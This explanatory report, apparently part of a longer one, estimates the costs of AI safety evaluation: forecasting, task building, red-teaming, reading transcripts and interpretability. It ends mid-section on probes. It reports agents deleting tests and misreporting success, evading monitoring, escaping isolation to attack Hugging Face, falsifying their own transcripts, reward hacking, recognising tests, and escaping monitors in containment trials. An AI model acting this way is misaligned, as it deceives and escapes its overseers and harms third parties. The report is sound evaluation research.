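When a test finds no failures, counting failures discards information, because some prompts may have come much closer to causing one than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information to predict failures before any have occurred. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest-scoring prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study rare events such as record floods, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten prompts and extend it to rarer ones.

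A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between these points, −ln *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln *p* by 1.5 again, so the forecast probability is 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000, although the tester has tried only 1,000.

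Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also tested misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. The gap was smaller in the cases where forecasting matters most, when no instruction in the test set had pushed the probability above one half. In those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

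The forecasts in these experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the test and deployment prompts came from the same source. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

The method takes little compute when a developer can read the probability of a fixed answer directly from the model. For open-ended answers, Jones and colleagues had to sample each prompt 100 to 500 times. An agentic version with 1,000 situations and 100 runs of each would cost $9 million at $90 a run. A tester would therefore need a cheaper way to estimate how close each run came to misbehaving.

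Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later found a serious weakness in the forecast. They used it to predict how likely a model was to begin its answer to toxic prompts from real users with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In their example of how this can happen, one prompt in 100 million breaks a model, so a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. If the scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare kind, no way of fitting a line to them can fix the forecast.

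Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 in their two main experiments, but a gentler version of the training on the toxic prompts cut it by a factor of only 3.2. The training requires scores on large sets of tasks, so it would save money mainly for someone who needs many forecasts from small samples. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, and they recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

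Forecasting seems most useful for warning of problems. A forecast of misbehaviour at deployment scale is a good reason to delay a release, but a reassuring forecast is weak evidence of safety if the test may have missed a whole kind of situation.

### Estimating a rare probability without waiting for it

Another approach is to make failures more common during the test and then correct for the change. In importance sampling, the tester draws samples from an altered distribution in which failures happen more often, and weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose an altered model fails in 10 of 100 runs, and each of those failures was 10,000 times more likely than under the original model. Each failure counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 10 × (1/10,000) /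 100, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary testing would need 300,000 runs without a failure to establish a bound that low.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often random inputs lead very small models to produce a particular token. The tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. Wu and Hilton checked the estimates by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Importance sampling gave the best results.

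Wu and Hilton also tested a method that doesn't need to find any failures. It splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every pairing, so that 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. They remain interested in such methods because some failures may be too hard to find by search, such as those of a model that behaves well only while it detects signs of being in training.

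Several groups extended this work in 2026.

- Angell and colleagues moved from single tokens to whole answers. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000.
- Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly rewrote parts of a text in a way that favours unusual results. They used a tiny model trained on children's stories and asked how often it wrote something hard to read.
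- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. For certain events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the cost of the retraining. The larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

These estimates can be badly wrong without any visible sign. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. The method based on recombined internal states tended to overestimate instead. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable in audits for catastrophic risk. A tester should not report a zero as evidence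 that the event is impossible.

If a tenfold to twentyfold saving carried over to agents, the $27 million bound would cost between $1.35 million and $2.7 million. But none of these experiments used long agentic runs, and errors compound as outputs get longer, because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for every token the model writes. If each ratio is off by 1% in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is off by a factor of about 21,000, and the agent in the 40-hour example writes a million tokens. Yang and colleagues limit the problem by penalising the altered copy for differing too much from the original, but they tested this only on small models.

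Producing severe failures on purpose is also somewhat dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, so an agentic version would need a well-isolated test environment. Altering a model in these ways requires access to its weights, the numbers that define it. Developers have this access, but outside testers who rent a model through an API do not, so they would still have to pay for ordinary runs.

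## Building new test tasks

Testing many different tasks once each gives a tighter bound on misbehaviour than repeating a few, but it requires building more tasks. Building a task has four stages: design, a trial by skilled people, scoring, and a search for shortcuts. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher said that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of measuring time horizons. Rein expected that payments to the people who attempt the tasks would eventually make up most of the cost, as tasks grew to take weeks or months.

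### From an idea to a usable task

Designers write a task from scratch or adapt a real piece of work to the test environment. One of METR's harder tasks asks the agent to repair a neural network whose internal representations of words have been scrambled. Designers can't make a long task by stringing short ones together. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long task needs steps that depend on one another, as in debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault. For a propensity evaluation, the designer also has to give the agent an opportunity to misbehave.

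To trial a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of 4, 6 and 18 hours, the ordinary mean is 9.3 hours and the geometric mean is 7.6. The trial also helps in interpreting alignment evidence. If no person can finish the task honestly, an agent that cheats may have had no honest way to succeed, which makes the result harder to interpret.

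If a program can't score the results of a task, people have to grade them, which moves part of the expense from building the test to running it. If a grader earns $100 an hour and spends two hours on each result, grading adds $200 to every run, or $50,000 to a test of 250 runs.

A shortcut lets a model score well on a task without doing the intended work. METR runs each task six times per model and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but faulty tasks, broken infrastructure and these reviews stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. Each new model may find shortcuts that earlier ones missed, so testers should budget for this search for each one.

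### What the human trial costs

A human baseline is a measured attempt by a skilled person at the same task the model is given. The cost of baselines for one task is

baseline cost = successful attempts wanted × hours per attempt × hourly pay / share of attempts that succeed

If three people are each paid $100 an hour and all succeed, an eight-hour task costs $2,400 and a 160-hour task costs $48,000. A common error is to budget only for these successes. If half of all attempts fail, the tester needs six attempts to get three successes, and the costs double to $4,800 and $96,000, assuming that failed attempts last as long as successful ones.

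Rein's recollection of METR's spending is consistent with the lower figures. Rein thought the baselines for HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), the main set of tasks in METR's suite, had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. At $100 an hour, $100,000 pays for 1,000 hours of work, enough for three successful attempts at each of 41 eight-hour tasks but only two 160-hour tasks. RE-Bench, a separate METR set of machine-learning research tasks, takes engineers about eight hours per task, so three attempts at one task would cost about $2,400 at this rate.

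The hourly rate affects who will take part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR study that compared developers working with and without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and Becker and colleagues believe this changed who volunteered. More developers also declined because they did not want to work without AI. The same reluctance could make it hard to hire someone for a 160-hour baseline, a month of work without AI tools. At $150 an hour, three successful attempts would cost $72,000.

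The table shows the cost of one task of each length. The hours are invented, labour costs $100 an hour throughout, and the run costs come from scaling the earlier 40-hour example.

| Stage | 8-hour task | 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Design and test environment (40 and 200 hours) | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Scoring rules (16 and 80 hours) | $1,600 | $8,000 |
| Human baselines (three successes, half of attempts fail) | $4,800 | $96,000 |
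| Ten pilot runs by an agent | $600 | $11,700 |
| Reading those runs for shortcuts (10 and 100 hours) | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $12,000 | $145,700 |

Human baselines make up 40% of the cost of the short task and 66% of the cost of the long one. A suite of 50 short tasks would cost $600,000, and a suite of 50 long tasks would cost $7.3 million.

A propensity evaluation may not need all of this. One successful attempt is enough to show that the task can be done honestly, and the tester needs a reliable average time only if the safety argument refers to task length. If the tester needs one success instead of three and the failure rate stays the same, the long task costs $81,700.

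### How METR's suite ran out of hard tasks

METR's time-horizon suite shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and timed people with relevant expertise to estimate how hard each task was. The first suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. By November, METR (2025) was building longer tasks because frontier models could already complete many of the existing ones.

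METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also updated 53 tasks and redefined 40 of them. It therefore removed or redefined 55 of the original 170 tasks, about a third, within a year, usually because of confusing instructions, easy shortcuts or scoring errors. Other organizations that build test tasks should expect to repair some of theirs too.

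The extra tasks made the measurements more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and estimated the times for the rest.

By the end of February, METR considered the larger suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

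METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

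A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If tests keep up with the models, the cost of three successful baselines for one task will rise from $12,000 at 40 hours to about $120,000 at 400 hours, at the same pay. Calendar time will also become a problem. At the current pace, the horizon would reach 640 hours in a little over 14 months. A task of that length takes one person 16 weeks of full-time work, about as long as the horizon would take to double.

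Estimating how long a task takes avoids this cost, but makes the result less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task's context than someone doing similar work in their own job. Estimated times may therefore be good enough to track a trend, but they are a weak basis for a rule that applies when a model reaches, say, a 40-hour horizon.

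Replacing tasks also makes it harder to compare results from year to year. The January changes raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. They also cut the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. A tester can check for such shifts by running old models on the new tasks, but this costs money, and some models are no longer available. METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured.

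Publishing tasks may shorten a test's useful life. In March 2026, about 15% of METR's suite was public. METR (2026) found that excluding the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, though most other models' horizons changed little. One possible explanation for such a drop is that a model had seen some of the public tasks, or similar ones, during training. But keeping tasks secret limits where testers can run a model. For open models, METR has to find a hosting company that will not store data from its private tasks.

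AI models have so far been little help with design. According to the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations good enough to use. Faisal reports some progress, saying that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

### Measuring what a budget can achieve

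METR has also tried a measure that uses an existing problem with a record of human effort. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and skilled people would improve a result by the same amount. People are better value than the agent only on larger budgets.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

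1. *Price human progress.* Two leading contestants estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.
2. *Run the agents.* Six models started from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and GPUs.
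3. *Check the gains.* Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared.
4. *Find where the costs are equal.* GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon was $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8's was $3,300. At METR's rate, $3,300 spent on people would buy an improvement of about 1.3%.

METR valued the contestants' work at about $250,000 but didn't have to pay for it. The task also lacks the sharp ceiling of a pass-or-fail test, because an agent can keep improving the time. But each run was expensive, with GPU experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its own inefficient set-up.

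The result depends heavily on the estimated human cost. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000 instead of $2,500, and would rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also notes that METR did not test the newest models available at the time, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.

This kind of test can also become less useful over time. Once agents have found the easy improvements, later agents starting from the same record will find fewer. Developers may train their models on the contest, and METR found signs of such contamination when it started agents from a much older record. If agents ever match people at every budget, the two cost curves will no longer cross, so the measure will be undefined.

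The expenditure horizon measures capability, but the runs also produced some evidence about behaviour. Some agents gained time with brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the score first reached the target. METR calls this a special case of reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's was worth keeping. A propensity evaluation can't reuse the contest's human record as easily, because it tracks the speed of each entry but not how honestly anyone worked.

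### Tests that models don't recognise

Evaluation awareness makes tasks more expensive to build because they have to be realistic. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and precisely described, which makes them fair to people and agents and easy to score. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with an existing code base. A task without any of this may look like a test. To hide the task's purpose, the designer may have to supply years of project files, colleagues who answer messages and unfinished work unrelated to the test, and keep all of it consistent.

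Building a realistic test task gets harder as runs get longer, because the agent has more chances to notice something artificial. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of noticing at each step. It then has a 95% chance of finishing a 50-step run without noticing, but only a 14% chance of finishing a 2,000-step run that way. To bring the longer run back to 95%, the designer would have to make the giveaways about 40 times rarer.

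METR suggests highly realistic simulations as one possible answer, but says it is unclear whether they are feasible. METR may also explore how companies could track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use, which would not require building a simulation. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to tell when they are being evaluated. A test environment that last year's model mistook for real use may therefore need more work to convince the next model.

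A tester can work out how much realism is worth by comparing it with the cost of extra runs. Suppose the tester needs 3,000 runs that the model does not recognise as tests, at $90 each.

1. In a pilot, the model fails to recognise 10% of runs. The tester needs 30,000 runs, which cost $2.7 million.
2. A more realistic environment raises that share to 50%. The tester now needs 6,000 runs, which cost $540,000.
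3. The improvement is worth up to $2.16 million for this model, the difference between the two bills.

The tester should measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, both before and after paying for realism, because convincing file names and messages may make no difference. The calculation still assumes that the runs in which the model doesn't recognise the test are typical of real use.

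### Secure environments and unpublished flaws

Some tests, especially those that measure hacking ability, need a secure environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. A budget for such tests should include time for specialists to try to break out of the environment before the agent gets access, and again for each stronger model. Even then, the environment may fail. Chan told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

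Cybersecurity tests may also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

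At those prices, ten tasks with one flaw each would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any design work. Once the software's maker fixes the flaws and publishes the details, later models can learn about them in training, which makes them less useful as test material. If the set lasts for three models, the flaws alone cost about $170,000 to $330,000 per model.

One frontier AI company suggested to Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. This would avoid the purchase price, but the tester would be sending a capable hacking agent to probe systems without their owners' consent.

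## Red-teaming and expert reading of the records

An automated score can record whether an agent finished its task, but it takes skilled people to look for situations where a model fails, read the record of what it did, judge what it was trying to do, and investigate when something goes wrong.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which AI agents did real programming work. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of software tests deleted a failing one, then reported that it had converted the tests. The code compiled and passed an automated style check, so the work would have counted as a success if scored on those checks. A reader of the agent's notes could see that it knew about the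 missing test. It is harder to tell whether the agent meant to mislead the user or just wrote a careless summary, and the two faults need different remedies.

### Expert hours needed to find a failure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has published the best-known figures on how the effort needed to find failures has changed. Its red-teamers looked for universal jailbreaks, general methods of getting past a model's safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as roughly 40-fold between model generations. The red-teamers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

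At an assumed $150 an hour, the price of finding one failure rose from $25 to $1,050, which is still small next to the cost of long agentic tests. A search that finds nothing costs more, because the red team has to show that it searched hard enough. The rule of three applies to hours as well as runs. If failures turn up at a steady average rate, experts must search for about 3*T* hours without finding one to claim with 95% confidence that the average time to a failure is at least *T* hours. For an average of 7 hours, they would need 21 hours without a failure, at a cost of $3,150. If the average rose another 40-fold, to 280 hours, they would need 840 hours, or 21 weeks of one person's full-time work, at a cost of $126,000.

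The steady rate is a generous assumption, because experts try their best ideas first. Once a team has run out of ideas, more hours without a finding are weak evidence, and the money is better spent on a second team with different skills. Red teams should log who searched, what they looked for, and the hours that produced nothing, so that others can tell a thorough search from a brief one.

An average over all kinds of failure can also be misleading. Davies reports that getting past the safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with published weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A budget should therefore estimate the cost of finding each kind of failure separately.

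All of these figures concern safeguards meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, so they don't show that the newer models are better aligned. A developer can strengthen a filter that blocks dangerous answers without changing what the model does when it works alone on an innocent request. The improvement also didn't come from the models' growing capability. In Davies's data, capability scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies credits engineering investment for the gains.

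The figures do show that the effort needed to find a failure can rise very quickly, and that capability scores predict it poorly. Searching for misalignment probably takes even longer than testing for misuse. A misuse red-teamer can usually tell at once whether the model has given a forbidden answer, but someone looking for deception has to read what the agent did and decide whether it was deceptive. The agent may also have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

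### How long the reading takes

The time needed to read the records of a test is

reading hours = records × length of each × share read ÷ reading speed

A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour. The record of the 40-hour task priced earlier has 4 million tokens, so reading it in full takes 200 hours and costs $20,000 at $100 an hour, compared with $292 to run and grade the task. Reading the records of all 250 runs in full would cost $5 million, which is impractical. Reading 1% of each record takes 500 hours in total and adds $50,000 to the $73,000 cost of the runs.

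The length in the formula is the length of the record, not the number of tokens the model processed. The developer's invoice for that run would list about 202 million processed tokens, and using that figure would overstate the reading time about fiftyfold. Assuming that people read code and machine output as fast as ordinary prose would understate it. Timing two or three readers on a few real records gives a better estimate of reading speed. The budget also needs hours for writing up the findings and getting a second opinion on doubtful cases.

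Reading a small share of the records helps only if it includes the right passages. If a record contains one incriminating passage, a reader who picks 1% of the text at random has about a 99% chance of missing it. Readers therefore depend on tools such as keyword search or another AI model to direct them to suspicious passages.

### Anthropic's flagged records

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on how the company oversees its own agents, which made over a billion decisions in a month. Monitoring flagged about 100,000 records a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to people.

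If Anthropic wanted people to read 1% of the flagged records in full, they would have to read 1,000 a week. The table shows how much work that would take for three assumed record lengths, if each reader covers 20,000 tokens an hour, costs $100 an hour and reads for 30 hours a week.

| Average length of a record | Hours a week for 50 records | Hours a week for 1,000 records | Readers needed for 1,000 | Cost per year for 1,000 |
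|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 50 | 1,000 | 33 | $5.2 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 250 | 5,000 | 167 | $26 million |
| 4 million tokens | 10,000 | 200,000 | 6,667 | $1.04 billion |

A large developer could easily afford this if the records were short, but if they were as long as those of the 40-hour task, it would need more readers than it could plausibly hire. As agents take on longer work, the cost of reading rises even if the number of flagged records stays the same.

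How the readers choose the records also matters. If they read 1,000 flagged records at random and find nothing serious, the rule of three puts the share of serious cases below 0.3%, which still allows up to 300 among that week's 100,000. The 50 records that reach people can't support a bound like this, because they were presumably the ones that looked worst. A developer with only a few hundred hours for reading could split them between the worst-looking records, a random sample of the other flagged ones, and a random sample of the unflagged ones, which is the only group that can reveal what the monitoring misses.

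Human review can hold up other work too. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that by spring, Anthropic was receiving new training environments faster than it could vet them, and flagged cases were queued for human review. Developers already use AI to decide what people should read first. For example, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes priority scores for possible misuse. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would have taken people about 8 million hours at one minute per transcript. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which the company's models had reached the open internet.

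### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the most fully documented outside investigation of agents' behaviour so far. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and many of them had tasks that could not be solved as intended. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

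*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six because the first set of records was incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | Share of relevant agent activity covered | State of the findings |
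|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285 | Unknown at the time | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | About 30% | Main kinds of message mapped, extent of coordination unclear |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | Order of events established, falsified records discovered |

If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would not have learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Anyone who budgets for an investigation should expect to ask for more data after the first look.

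They also checked whether the final set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and having AI agents search the transcripts for whoever wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more, and failed on one. Other reviewers can use this check whenever they have two independent records of the same events.

The investigators needed extensive access. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. OpenAI also let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol as a research tool, removed its usual cybersecurity filters after they got in the way, and raised its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves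 or question the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut that model down.

They relied on AI because there was too much to read. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, reading all 1,300 would take 195,000 hours by the reading-time formula. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days have 216 hours, enough to read about 0.1% of the material, or fewer than two transcripts.

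Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and took no payment. If all three worked 50-hour weeks for the four weeks from the first visit to publication, their labour at $150 an hour would be worth another $90,000, and computing would make up about four-fifths of the total cost. Human attention was still scarce, however. The AI agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the twelve, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final output.

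The AI agents also made mistakes that took some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data when drawing an early chart. Another described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive, as a careful human reader probably would have. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, since copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

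The investigation left several questions open. The agents rarely discussed deceiving people in their written reasoning, but the searches could have missed a few serious cases. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified results. Those the investigators noticed were obvious small tests, and they may have missed subtler ones. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how they later compromised OpenAI's own systems. Some of these questions matter more for a safety case than the ones the investigators could answer. METR had called for investigations into how such motives arise in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

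An incident takes more resources than the outside investigation alone. OpenAI also ran its own investigation and brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. After agents acted against real people during a hacking test at AISI, it paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and put several teams to work on security. AISI reported the incident in August and could resume most testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A tester with a fixed yearly budget should leave some time free for interruptions like this.

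Other expert reviews are much smaller, such as Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, although it made no redactions. A review that relies only on the company's report takes far fewer hours, but it can test only the reasoning and has to take the facts on trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. METR should be able to check more of the company's claims as a result, but it will also have far more to read.

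### Written reasoning as cheap evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, often called the chain of thought, before they act. This text is evidence that takes little work to gather, because an agent may state its intentions in plain language, while someone who sees only its actions has to infer them from thousands of commands. In METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025), simple methods of monitoring this text were enough to detect and catalogue cheating in its tests. METR also concluded from the text that the models knew their cheating went against the user's intentions, which a score could not have shown.

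The agents' written reasoning changed how investigators understood the Hugging Face attack. Early reports said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. Their reasoning suggested that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. AI readers labelled this as the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and searching for solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Reasoning also helped expose the falsified results. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run an ordinary command that returned the wrong output, and its next thought was that the trick had worked.

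This evidence is becoming less dependable. AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes.

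A model that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning has less need to reveal how it reached a decision. It won't necessarily hide a plan, and a long agentic task may still require written notes. AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave out such content in ordinary use.

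AISI also tested a monitor that sees only a model's actions. It told models to break out of simulated secure environments. In the weakest of these, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model whose developer AISI did not name. The Mythos version refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

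Developers can also damage this evidence by accident. MINT Research reports that errors in Anthropic's set-up caused some training runs to reward or penalise the model for its written reasoning. This can teach a model to write the reasoning that training favours, regardless of what it then does, which makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

The loss would make reviewing the records more expensive, because people would have to read more of each one. In the test with 250 runs of the 40-hour task, readers might need to read only 1% of each record if they could use the agent's written reasoning to find the passages that matter. That would take 500 hours and cost $50,000. If they had to reconstruct the agent's intentions from its actions and this meant reading 10%, it would take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000, nearly seven times the cost of the runs. They would also be less sure of what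 the agent had intended.

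## The cost of interpretability studies

As models' written reasoning becomes less dependable, developers can instead look for evidence of a model's intentions in its internal activity. At each layer of a model, every token of text produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. To do this, researchers usually need the model's weights, which testers who rent access to a model don't have.

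The cost of an interpretability study depends on the method. A probe checks a model's activations for one thing, such as evaluation awareness. A dictionary breaks the activations down into thousands or millions of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Circuit tracing follows how features combine to produce one answer.

| Method | Computing | Storage | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
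| Probe | One pass of the labelled examples through the model | Small | Labelling examples |
| Dictionary | Grows with the model's width and number of layers, and with the number of features | Grows with width, layers and the amount of text | Working out what features mean |
| Circuit tracing | Can grow with the square of the number of layers | As for a dictionary | Hours for each short prompt |

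### Probes

To build a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers label some records as tests and others as real use, run the model on them, and save the activations from one layer. They then fit a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups, and check it on records they held back.

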